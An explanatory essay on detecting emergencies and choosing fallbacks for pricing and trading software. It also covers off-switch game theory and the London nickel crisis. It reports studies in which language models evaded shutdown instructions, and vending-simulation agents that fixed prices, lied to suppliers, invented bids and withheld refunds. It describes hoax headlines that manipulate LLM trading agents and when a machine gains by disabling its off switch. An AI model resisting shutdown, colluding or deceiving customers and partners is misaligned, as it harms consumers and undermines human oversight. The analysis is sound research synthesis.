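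*AI-driven early infectious disease detection in Dutch primary care* reports that a language model flagged a small group of similar, unusual consultations in family doctors' notes from February 2020, before the Netherlands confirmed its first case of COVID-19. The paper presents this as evidence of early detection. The result is encouraging, but the researchers ran the test years later, when they knew which cluster mattered. In February 2020, a doctor would have had to pick it out from whatever else the model flagged that winter.

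Checking alerts can take a lot of work because many are false. Zhang (2026), in *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention*, pooled studies of outbreak-alert systems and estimated that 36% of their alerts were true. This is only a rough guide, because Zhang screened the studies alone and the estimate's margin runs from 14% to 66%. Individual systems also differ enormously. In Sierra Leone, 5.6% of community alerts for Ebola, or about one in 18, were correct. For a disease that deadly, 17 wasted visits for each real case may well be acceptable. Wrongly capping an optimizer on 17 evenings might not be, so an operator who copies a threshold from public health should first compare the consequences of errors in the two settings.

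Using a language model to detect changes early can also produce more false alarms. *Contextualized Early Detection of Online Firestorms* (2026) used one to spot online discussions that were about to turn into mass outrage. The model caught 98% of them but raised more false alarms than when it judged whole discussions afterwards. A warning required at least three different contributors, so that one angry person could not trigger it.

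Wording can mislead a model as well. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested how well models sort descriptions of violent or political events, 1,000 from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon, into categories such as battles, protests and violence against civilians. Four general-purpose models were right 62–79% of the time, while two models that Muki and Owolabi had trained on African conflict data scored 94–97%. Adding loaded phrases to the descriptions changed up to two-thirds of the general models' answers in Cameroon, but hardly any of the specially trained models' answers. The general models were small, and the largest current models would probably do better. Still, if a trigger treats riots differently from protests, a reporter's choice of words should not determine whether fares can rise.

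Another approach starts with the internal alarm and then looks for its cause. *Interpretable Systematic Risk around the Clock* (2026) asks a language model for the likely cause of sudden jumps in the American stock market, given each jump's size and direction and the headlines from the same period. The model therefore doesn't have to judge every headline in the world. But it may choose the wrong headline, because a plausible one is nearly always available. A designer can reduce this risk by letting the model answer that nothing fits, and by testing it on jumps paired with headlines from the wrong day.

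News may also help least when an operator needs it most. In *When Valid Signals Fail* (2026), an automated trading program received a language model's summary of company news, along with some economic indicators. It did worse than the same program without them in the first half of 2025, when worries about the whole economy dominated the market, and better in the calmer second half. The first-half gap was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, so it could be chance. But it fits the general problem that a program learns to use a signal in one set of conditions and then has to use it in another.

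### Slow changes and feedback

A company can miss a large change if it happens slowly. Suppose demand in a district rises by 1% a week, and the software compares each week with the average of the previous four. Each week's demand is then about 2.5% above that average, which is well within normal variation. After a year demand has risen by 68%, but no alarm has sounded because the average rose too.

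A fixed reference would catch slow drift, but it would also raise an alarm every summer. Operators can use a recent reference to detect sudden jumps and an old one, adjusted for the season, to detect slow drift. The old reference also helps during a long emergency. If a blackout lasts three weeks, the recent reference will soon consist mostly of blackout data, and the return of power may set off another alarm.

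The system's own decisions can also hide a change. In the invented Kyiv district where higher fares bring out more drivers, 110 people ask for a ride at 350 hryvnias and 80 at 500. Suppose 80 requests are normal for that hour. If the software responds to an emergency by raising the fare to 500, requests fall back to 80, and a monitor that counts requests detects nothing unusual. When a cap then lowers the fare to 350, requests jump to 110 and the monitor may report a new emergency. It would be better to count the people who open the app, before they see a fare.

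If a sepsis alert leads a nurse to treat a patient early and the patient never develops sepsis, the hospital's records will show a false alarm. A manager who raises the alert threshold to reduce these false alarms would remove some of the most useful alerts.

### Faked emergencies

When an alarm changes prices or stops trading, some people have a reason to set it off. If drivers all log off at once, they create a real shortage in the data, and fares rise. If passengers could trigger a fare cap by reporting danger, they would have a reason to do so to lower fares. A fake news story can similarly set off many automated traders at once.

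Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, showed three language models a made-up headline about an investigation into a company whose shares they held. Two sold every time and the third sold 77% of the time, usually the whole holding. The researchers then replayed hoaxes that had moved real markets. One was a version of the fake press release that erased 2.2 billion dollars of the technology company Emulex's market value within 16 minutes in 2000. All three models sold every time they were shown it.

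The models differed more on two other hoaxes, a message from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account in 2013 and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023. Two models sold in at least 90% of cases. The third held its shares in 318 of 324, and nearly always explained that the report needed confirmation. One of the two that sold had at first done so in only 28% of cases, when shown the 2013 message word for word, and had often mentioned the hack. After Wang and Saxena replaced President Obama's name with "the President", it sold in 96%. It had apparently recognised the old hoax from its training data, which would not help it detect a new one.

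In a simulated market with 200 automated traders that behaved like one of these models, the single fake headline caused a fall of at least 5% in 92% of runs. Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 published designs for trading programs based on language models and found that none required a second source before acting on a report.

A second source helps only if an attacker can't control both. A news site that repeats the Associated Press provides no extra confirmation if someone has hacked the Associated Press. The system's own data may be a better check, because a real explosion near a station should also change the number of people trying to leave it, and faking that change would take hundreds of accounts near the station. When a real attack has only just begun, though, the second signal may not exist yet.

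## What should a system do once it suspects an emergency?

While a company waits for a second signal, its software still has to set a fare for everyone who opens the app. It needs a fallback, a simpler or more cautious behaviour for when the operator no longer trusts the system's normal policy. A fallback that is safe in one setting can be harmful in another.

| Fallback | Safe when | Harmful when |
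|---|---|---|
| Hold the last output | An online shop loses its feed of competitors' prices for ten minutes | A ride-hailing app freezes a fare that has already quadrupled |
| Tighten the cap | Hotels near an evacuated town have a fixed number of rooms | Power stations pay more for fuel than the cap lets them earn |
| Use a simple, tested rule | A driverless car treats one dark traffic light as a four-way stop | An app sends the nearest ambulance, and the shortest road runs through a wildfire |
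| Slow down | A pension fund can sell its shares over a week instead of a day | Software spaces out ambulance assignments |
| Hand over to people | A hospital's software flags three odd cases a day | Hundreds of cars ask the same few staff for help |
| Stop | A trading program has no unfinished trades | A trading program has bought shares but not yet the protection against a fall |

Once the software suspects an emergency, it is safer to go back to a fare from before the trouble began than to freeze the current one. Alarms come late, so the optimizer may have been responding to the emergency for several minutes by the time the software freezes the fare. To go back, the software has to keep a record of recent fares.

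A simple rule avoids this problem, but it works only if the information it uses is still correct. "Send the nearest car" needs a map of open roads, and a fire can make that map wrong as quickly as it makes the optimizer's forecasts wrong.

### Stopping has consequences too

Suppose a firm's program buys $10 million of shares and then sells futures of the same value, so that gains on one offset losses on the other. If the program stops before buying, the firm misses a small profit. If it stops after buying the shares but before selling the futures, and the market falls 5%, the firm loses $500,000. The effect of stopping depends on the position the firm holds at that moment.

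Researchers who study how to shut down AI systems differ on how much this matters. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the machine's task. That model suits a robot arm in a workshop better than it suits the trading firm. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) cites a 2023 proposal by Carey and Everitt that includes the stricter requirement that the shutdown itself cause no harm. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad likewise defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, because the right response to a shutdown request may vary.

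A system can also stop even if no one chose that fallback. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) describes a filter that lets software take only actions that a predictive model can verify as safe. The less accurate the model, the fewer actions pass, and if none pass, the system stops operating. A regime change makes predictions less accurate, so such a filter could shut down a dispatch system in the middle of a storm. The system's designers would need to prepare and test an action for that case.

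### When every system makes the same choice

A fallback that is safe for one system can be dangerous when thousands use it at once, as when trading firms withdrew from the market together on 6 May 2010.

Germany found a similar problem in its rules for rooftop solar panels. Each installation had to disconnect when the grid's frequency rose from its normal 50 hertz to 50.2, a sign of too much power. This helped when few houses had panels. By about 2011, so many had them that disconnecting them all on a sunny day could have removed more power than the European grid kept in reserve, turning a small surplus into a large shortage. From 2012 the government required many owners to refit their equipment so that installations would disconnect at different frequencies.

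Testing a single installation would not have revealed the fault. Designers can reduce the danger by varying the thresholds, adding random delays or cutting output gradually. These remedies are harder for competing companies to coordinate, since each would have to know roughly what the others' software will do. Companies may not even know they share a fallback, for example if several have built their pricing agents on the same language model.

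### Reading an objective in its context

An optimizer can keep following its objective in conditions that its designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine treat its stated objective as evidence about what the designer wanted in familiar conditions. In the paper's example, an engineer builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it only on grass and dirt, and her objective gives no sensible score for lava, so a robot that takes the objective literally may drive into lava.

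Their central assumption is that designers tend to choose objectives that work well in the conditions they have in mind:

P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(*β* × *V*)

Here *V* is how good the resulting behaviour would be in those familiar conditions, judged by the true objective, and *β* measures the designer's skill at choosing objectives. The machine then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true objective, given the stated one. If two possible objectives would have led to the same behaviour in every test, the stated objective gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

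Suppose a company tells its software to maximise revenue, and fares never exceeded twice the normal level in the weeks it used for testing. The company may care only about revenue, or it may also object to fares above three times normal. Both fit the tests equally well. In an emergency, the software compares two fares (the scores are invented):

| Fare | Score if only revenue matters | Score if very high fares do harm | Average | Worst case |
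|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice normal | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Four times normal | 14 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

A literal optimizer charges four times the normal fare, and so does one that is unsure what the company wants and averages the two possibilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst case, which here means charging twice the normal fare.

In the simulated tests, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The new method greatly reduced the number of routes that crossed lava, even when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. It did worse when a classifier had first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. A pricing system could have the same weakness if an earlier program had already labelled an evacuation as a busy evening.

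Worst-case planning needs a reference point to compare scores against. If the robot compares each route with staying where it is, it tends to stay put when it is very uncertain, much like a system that holds its last output. If it compares routes with its behaviour in training, it falls back on familiar behaviour. The second choice did best in these tests, probably because the test maps closely resembled the training maps. An emergency may differ more from normal conditions, so the result doesn't show which fallback a pricing system should use.

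The method also assumes that the machine is given the conditions the designer had in mind, that its list of possible objectives includes one close to the true objective, and that the designer's mistakes are random. A company that always forgets about people without smartphones breaks the last assumption. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. In Kyiv, such software might not offer drivers a bonus because it had never offered one before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be an important part of the solution.

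A simpler form of caution is to subtract a penalty from the score of any uncertain option. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this to language models that write several answers and submit the highest-scoring one, because the scoring model can be badly wrong about unusual answers.

### Choosing well without taking the maximum

Another approach limits how far software can depart from ordinary behaviour. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called it quantilization. The software ranks a collection of ordinary actions, such as fares that human managers might set, by expected score. It then picks at random from the top fraction, *q*, instead of taking the best one.

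With *q* = 0.1, the software chooses from the top 10%, so no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was in the original collection. If harm is never negative, this gives a bound:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from ordinary behaviour

Suppose one in 1,000 of the managers' fares would cause $1 million of harm that the score leaves out. The managers' expected harm is then $1,000 per decision. The quantilizer picks a harmful fare at most 1% of the time, so its expected harm is at most $10,000 per decision. If a harmful fare has the highest score, an ordinary optimizer picks it every time and does $1 million of harm per decision.

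The bound does not require knowing which actions are harmful, but MIRI's *New paper* (2015) notes that quantilizers behave poorly when decisions repeat. Suppose managers make the largest permitted price rise one time in ten, and the score always favours it. If each decision is independent, the chance that a manager makes that rise ten times in a row is about one in ten billion. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% every minute would make it every minute.

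Carey (2019) showed in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much good the score can leave out. If the missing part has no limit in either direction, only imitating the ordinary behaviour keeps any guarantee. Carey also compared quantilizers with an optimizer and an imitator in three simple simulations. In each, the optimizer scored well while doing the real task badly, and the quantilizers did better.

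Quantilizers compared less favourably with imitation. Choosing from the top 1% clearly beat imitation in a simulation of a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of these was a pinball game, the only task of the three to which the guarantee applied. The paper's abstract overstates these results by reporting that quantilization outperformed the baselines.

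In an emergency, there may also be no ordinary behaviour to copy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a closely related method that penalises software for straying from a model of trusted people's behaviour. In an unprecedented situation, such a model has too little evidence to rule out actions that those people would never take. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 can make an action up to ten times as likely as the model does, so if the model gives a disastrous action a 2% chance, the quantilizer may choose it up to 20% of the time. A quantilizer based on the people's actual behaviour would never choose it, because ten times zero is still zero.

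Cohen and colleagues proved that a policy with a nearly maximal score can stay close to the imitation in such cases. When they trained a language model under this kind of constraint, it behaved in ways they called bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, which would restore the protection in theory. But nobody has a practical version to test yet, and in a citywide emergency many systems could ask for help at once.

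### Reasons to accept being stopped

If people are to stop a machine, it must not prevent them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine that tries to serve a person has reason to leave its off switch alone. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off. If *U* is the action's value to the person, and *π* is the chance that the person allows it, then

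gain from waiting = E[*π* × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Suppose a machine estimates that a plan has an 80% chance of being worth 40 and a 20% chance of being worth −100. Acting at once is worth 12 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who always judges correctly would allow the plan only if it was good, so waiting for that person's decision is worth 80% of 40, or 32. Waiting is worth 20 more than acting at once because a stop would show that the plan was bad.

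The case for waiting weakens if the person makes mistakes. If the person answers wrongly 30% of the time, waiting is worth 16.4 and still beats acting. Above an error rate of about 38%, acting at once is better. If the machine is 99% sure that the plan is good, even a 3% error rate is too high to justify waiting. If it is certain, it gains nothing from asking, and any chance of a mistaken stop gives it a reason to disable its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which probably should not let the toddler switch it off.

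Making a machine more uncertain gives it more reason to wait for a person, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. In an emergency, software trained on calm months may instead stay too confident. Its calculation would then favour ignoring the person just when a correction was most valuable.

The game also assumes that asking does no harm, but if a delay in the example would reduce the payoff by more than 20, the machine does better to act. And as *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, a machine that can get the same information elsewhere may do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. The most basic assumption is that the machine's goal already matches the person's. A pricing program that maximises revenue has a different goal, so it has no such reason to accept a cap or a stop, and the company has to enforce the override outside the program.

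People and machines may also know different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two its code suits. Each combination is equally likely:

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
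|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person should allow the code only on the new system, for an average value of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the old system's code without asking and waits only with the new code, which could crash the computer. This is true even though the person is perfectly rational and the assistant sometimes acts against what the person would have chosen.

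A city dispatcher may know where a fire is while the software has the traffic data. If either could share all its information, the other could safely make the final decision. But Garber and colleagues show that giving the person somewhat more information can make the machine wait for their decision less often, so partial information-sharing doesn't guarantee more human control.

These are models of ideal decision-makers, and language models do not necessarily behave like them. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown 88–95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

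Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad reasonably concludes that a few results on one harmless task provide little evidence about catastrophes. The results are still a good reason to write an emergency override's stop instruction precisely and test it on the model in use.

### Language models running vending machines

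Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, has given language models control of a simulated business. In the original test, *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model ran one vending machine, and its performance often got worse over time even though each task was simple. The model started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee, according to The Decoder. The second version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Its published score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a competitive version called Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

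The instructions for the second version told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after a year. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished the test year with $8,017. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported that in the Arena version, Claude raised its price for Kit Kats by 75% when a competitor ran out of them. The Kyiv agreement allows the same increase for a taxi fare, but California allows only 10% for food in a declared emergency.

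It also agreed with a competitor to charge $3 for bottled water, and promised a customer a refund for an expired Snickers bar but never paid it. According to Futurism, the system sold chocolate to desperate competitors at a considerable markup and steered them to expensive suppliers.

Later models behaved differently. In April, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena test with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). The report relied on a post by Sam Altman, whose company, OpenAI, makes GPT-5.5. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Opus 4.8 turned down a proposal to fix prices, but its reasoning suggested that it feared a penalty. Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.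 The model also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

In a test reported in July, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines on a simulated San Francisco street. All three bought drinks for 1.50 dollars a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least 2.15 and then cut its own price to 2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). If 90 customers had split evenly among the machines at 2.15, each would have made a profit of 19.50 dollars. If the one-cent cut had drawn all 90 to Sol, Sol would have made 57.60.

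Opus 5 still won, with an average of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that the model invented supplier bids, broke agreements with competitors and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

A real shop gave a very different impression. In 2025 Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. *Project Vend* reported that the model raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It also let employees talk it into discounts. The comparison is imperfect because the model was older, had different instructions and sold to employees of the company that made it. Better comparisons are possible, since Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* describes seven real machines whose agents chose the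 stock, suppliers and prices.

The simulations show that a model told to maximise profit may exploit a shortage without anyone suggesting it, but not how often this would happen in a real emergency. The instructions encouraged ruthless play, and some models noticed that they were in a simulation, which Andon Labs thinks can make it easier for them to justify misconduct. The shortages were also mild, since they involved products such as Kit Kats, which nobody needed to survive.

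Researchers have built several similar tests, including a supermarket and groups of online stores, but *AutoVend* (2026) notes that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds. A more useful experiment would give the same model the same stock on an ordinary day and during a blackout, and vary only its instructions. It could also measure whether the model obeys a cap when breaking it would increase profit. Until someone runs such tests, a company has little reason to rely on a model's restraint. Models' behavior changed so much between versions in 2026 that an update could remove that restraint, whereas a hard cap in the checkout software would apply to every version.

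### Small steps first

A company doesn't have to choose between ignoring a warning and shutting everything down. If a step costs *C* when the alarm is false and prevents harm worth *B* when it is real, the company should take it once the probability of an emergency exceeds

*C* / (*B* + *C*)

Cheap steps therefore need less evidence. Here are four possible steps for a ride-hailing company after a sudden surge in demand, with invented costs and benefits in dollars:

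| Step | Cost if false | Benefit if real | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the current fares and alert staff | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Block further fare rises for ten minutes | 200 | 2,000 | 9% |
| Cap fares across the district | 5,000 | 10,000 | 33% |
| Stop sending cars into the area | 50,000 | 20,000 | 71% |

In the earlier invented example, a surge by itself had a 0.2% chance of being an attack, which justified only saving the fares and alerting staff. An official alert raised the chance to 64%, which was enough to justify the cap. A second, independent alert raised it to 99.9%, which was enough to justify no longer sending cars. If the company's only option were to stop sending cars, it would do nothing at 64%.

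The first steps also make the later ones work better. Saved fares provide a baseline price for the cap, and staff who already know about the surge can check the second signal sooner. If the alarm is false, the company can lift the block on fare rises after ten minutes, having lost little. But a car that has turned away from someone fleeing an attack may not get back in time, so the fourth step needs stronger evidence than its financial cost alone suggests.

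A staged response can be too slow if the software has to complete every step in order. After two reliable alerts, it should go straight to the fourth step. It also needs a gap between the level of evidence that starts a step and the level that reverses it. If the cap begins at 33% and ends as soon as the estimate drops to 32%, fares could change every minute. Ending the cap at 15% would prevent most of these changes.

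The thresholds depend on judgements that a detector cannot supply, such as whose losses to count. If the company counts only its own lost revenue and refunds, it may put the benefit of a cap at 1,000 dollars instead of 10,000, and the required probability rises from 33% to 83%. The software would then leave fares uncapped after the first official alert, even though its estimate of the danger had not changed.

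## Who should declare an emergency, and who should end it?

A ride-hailing company that counts only its own losses will tend to declare an emergency too late, so it is a poor choice as the sole decision-maker. The decision could instead go to an automatic rule, a regulator or exchange, or an elected government, with a court reviewing it afterwards. The London nickel crisis of March 2022 tested several of these options in a single dispute.

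### The London nickel crisis

The London Metal Exchange (LME) runs the world's largest market in industrial metal futures. Its clearing house, LME Clear, guarantees every trade and collects deposits, called margin, that grow with a trader's losses. A firm that has agreed to sell 1,000 tonnes of nickel at $30,000 a tonne is $20 million behind if the price reaches $50,000, and must deposit roughly that much cash. It can stop further losses by buying nickel contracts, but this pushes the price higher and puts more pressure on other sellers, which traders call a short squeeze.

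European rules had required the LME since January 2018 to have automatic controls on sudden price moves. It used a narrow, dynamic price band that moved with the market and blocked typing errors, and a much wider, static band that was meant to slow larger moves. The *Final Notice* (2025) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, says the LME never told the market about the static band and hardly mentioned it in its own manuals.

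The static band first stopped a trade in any metal in the early hours of Monday 7 March, eleven days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Staff in Hong Kong, who monitored the market overnight, widened it from 2,350 dollars to 6,000 to let trading continue. London staff then suspended and restored the bands several times during the day, as nickel rose from just under 30,000 dollars to about 50,000.

Senior managers considered a price limit and a suspension that day but decided against both. Matthew Chamberlain, the LME's chief executive, thought fear of sanctions explained the rise, so he considered the market orderly. The FCA later noted that no manager asked how the price could have climbed so fast if the bands were working. No one told the Hong Kong team to call if the price kept climbing.

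The judgments and the regulator's findings give this timeline for the next morning:

| London time, 8 March | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 am | Trading opens below $50,000 |
| 4:49 am | With nickel at $60,000, Hong Kong staff switch off both price bands |
| About 5:30 am | Chamberlain wakes and checks the price |
| About 5:50 am | He concludes that the market is disorderly |
| 6:08 am | Nickel peaks at $101,365 |
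| 7:24 am | LME Clear calculates that members would owe another $19.75 billion by 9:00 |
| 8:15 am | The LME suspends nickel trading |
| 12:05 pm | It cancels all the day's trades |

The Hong Kong staff were following their training, which had taught them to look for typing errors and faulty algorithms. Traders were also contacting them to ask why the system was rejecting genuine orders. The staff sent routine emails about the price to mailboxes that nobody read at night. Chamberlain did not learn that the bands were off until about the next day.

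At 9 am he and at least 24 other executives met remotely for 52 minutes. Nobody took formal notes, according to the High Court's *Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange* (2023). The LME expected at least five members to default if the morning's trades stood and LME Clear collected margin at their prices. LME Clear would then have had to buy nickel to close the defaulters' positions, which would have raised the price and could have caused further defaults.

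A second option was to keep the trades but calculate margin from Monday's closing price of 48,078 dollars a tonne. Members would then have owed only 570 million dollars more, according to the appeal judgment, or 750 million according to the High Court. But LME Clear would have guaranteed trades at up to 100,000 dollars a tonne with deposits based on less than half that price. The executives also rejected changing the prices of the trades, because that would have bound people to deals they never made.

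Chamberlain therefore cancelled about $12 billion of trades. Nobody at the meeting could say when trading had become disorderly, so he chose Monday's close as the cutoff, which he regarded as the last moment when the market was sound.

The cancellation spared members who could not pay, at the expense of traders who had sold at the high prices. The investment firm Elliott said it had lost $456 million in profits, the trading firm Jane Street said it had lost about $15 million, and both sued. Jane Street argued that people should be able to trust trades made in good faith, and that an exchange should cancel them only after rigorous analysis (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*).

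The High Court dismissed both claims in November 2023. Elliott appealed, arguing that the LME should have heard from the traders who stood to lose and found out why the price had jumped. If it had investigated the jump, it would have learned that its own staff had removed the bands.

The Court of Appeal rejected these arguments in *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024). The law requires an exchange to be able to cancel trades in exceptional cases, and the judges thought this was plainly one. The LME had warned in its suspension notice that it might reverse trades, so traders had almost four hours to object. Knowing about the bands would not have changed the decision, because the market would still have been disorderly and LME Clear still short of margin. The appeal judges did correct the High Court on one principle, holding that judges must decide for themselves whether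 a procedure was fair, instead of leaving that largely to the exchange.

The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal on 29 January 2025, and three other groups of claimants then dropped their cases, according to the LME's *Judicial review* page. Seven weeks later the FCA fined the LME 9.2 million pounds, its first such action against a British exchange. The fine was for inadequate controls, training and procedures for alerting senior managers, not for cancelling the trades. It would have been 13.2 million pounds if the LME had not settled early.

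The Court of Appeal treated the price bands as a check against mistakes, which a trader could pass by confirming that an order was genuine. The FCA found that they were also supposed to slow genuine trading when it threatened the market. On the FCA's view, the LME removed one of its protections and then used an exceptional power to cancel the resulting trades. The cancellation could still be lawful, but a court that considers only that question will miss much of what went wrong.

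The FCA said in its press release that the LME's failings had let the price rise much faster than would otherwise have been possible. The LME replied that the FCA had not found that the bands could have prevented the underlying disorder, according to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025). Both statements can be true. No band would have removed the main cause, which was a set of very large positions that traders held mostly outside the exchange, where the LME could not see them. But a slower rise would have given someone in London more time to wake up and respond.

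The market reopened on 16 March with a daily price limit of 5%, which the LME widened in steps to 15%. Nickel fell by the full limit on each of the first four days, from about $48,000 to about $31,400. News during the closure may explain part of the fall, but Chamberlain was probably wrong to think Monday's close was a sound price. The emergency may well have begun a day before the LME declared it.

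### Five possible decision-makers

| Who decides | Speed | Information | Incentives | Legitimacy | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | Seconds | Only what it measures | Those of whoever wrote it | Depends on who approved it | People can push a reading past the trigger |
| Company | Minutes, if staff are on duty | Detailed data on its own service | Often earns more by waiting | Weak | It can ignore emergencies that are profitable |
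| Regulator or exchange | Minutes to weeks | Can compare several firms | May protect its members or its reputation | Comes from statute | Firms it deals with every day can lobby it |
| Elected government | Hours to weeks | Public needs and security warnings | Wants to be seen to act | Strongest | It can keep powers it no longer needs |
| Court, afterwards | Months to years | Evidence from both sides | Little stake in the result | Strong on legality | A rich litigant can outlast a poor one |

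An automatic rule is useful because people make the hard decision in advance, when nobody knows who will gain from it. The Hong Kong staff who switched off the price bands were relatively junior, and they were under pressure from customers who wanted higher-priced trades let through. A band they could not switch off would have protected them as well as the market.

A company can respond to an emergency that no rule covers, and it is often the first to know about one. Uber capped fares across New York within hours of the 2022 subway shooting, without officials having to draft a rule. But Uber adopted the policy it acted under only after a public outcry, and the policy still doesn't require it to act.

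The Court of Appeal deferred to the LME because it was an expert body with minutes or hours to decide, which is also the argument for leaving the decision to an exchange or regulator. But the LME also had an interest in the outcome, since it is a commercial company whose sister company would have had to absorb the defaults. Elliott's lawyers also complained that other traders had phoned Chamberlain that morning with their worries, and that at least one had urged him to cancel. The judges found that he had acted for the market as a whole, but an exchange will usually hear first from the members it knows best.

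Elected governments have the best claim to decide who should bear a loss. An emergency limit takes money or opportunities from some people to help others, as the Texas price order did with billions of dollars. Voters can remove a government they think chose badly. Governments also receive warnings of attacks that no company would receive. But they are weaker on technical knowledge, and they may be tempted to announce a limit because it looks decisive.

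A court rules too late to help during the emergency, but people who expect to explain themselves to one later are more likely to write down their reasons and warn those who will lose from their decisions. The nickel case shows the limits of court review. British law protects an exchange from paying damages for its regulatory decisions unless it acted in bad faith or breached human rights, and judges will not strike down an urgent decision merely because more inquiry would have been sensible.

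Whoever is best placed to start a cap may be the wrong party to end it. A company that earns more while fares are uncapped will tend to start a cap late and lift it early, while a government that gets credit for low fares may start it early and lift it late.

### Article 36 of the Digital Services Act

Article 36 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets officials declare a crisis and leaves companies to choose how to respond. It applies to the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million users a month in the EU. Negotiators added the article in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the EU's ban on the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik.

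Under the law, a crisis exists when "extraordinary circumstances lead to a serious threat to public security or public health" in the EU or a significant part of it. The law's introductory text, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, gives wars, emerging conflicts, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics as examples.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, needs a recommendation from the European Board for Digital Services before it can act in a crisis. Each of the 27 member states has one vote on the board, and a simple majority of 14 is enough. The Commission may then order a platform to assess whether its service contributes significantly to the crisis, limit any such contribution, and report back.

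The platform selects the measures, such as changing its ranking software, adding moderators or promoting official information. The Commission can tell it to reconsider a measure or, on the Board's recommendation, to stop using one. But according to the DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach*, the platform formally makes the final decision on what to do instead. This leaves the technical choice to the people who understand the software, but it also lets a reluctant company choose a weak measure.

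According to the article's text as published by Hannes Snellman, measures may last up to three months. The Commission can extend them by up to three months on the Board's recommendation, and must report to the European Parliament and the member states' governments within three months of the end of the crisis. A single decision therefore seems to last six months at most, though the article does not expressly forbid a new one.

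The time limit and the Board's role answered some early critics. The first draft would have let the Commission alone declare a crisis, with no fixed end, and 38 civil-society groups objected. ARTICLE 19's *EU* statement, which carried their concerns, also criticised negotiators for adding the mechanism behind closed doors at the last minute. The DSA Observatory still considers the definition of a crisis too broad, since a threat is enough and several long-running problems, such as climate change, might qualify. That is a fair worry about a power over what people can read. But a narrow definition would probably have failed to cover the next crisis, as Spain's first rule on emergency prices failed to cover a train crash.

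The Commission does not appear to have used Article 36 so far, so nobody knows how quickly the Board could vote. Facebook could switch on its "break the glass" measures as soon as its own staff agreed, and a false rumour during a riot can do its damage before delegates from 27 countries have met. In November 2025 the Commission was preparing a separate protocol with the Board for major incidents of information manipulation, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

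### Financial rescues that start automatically

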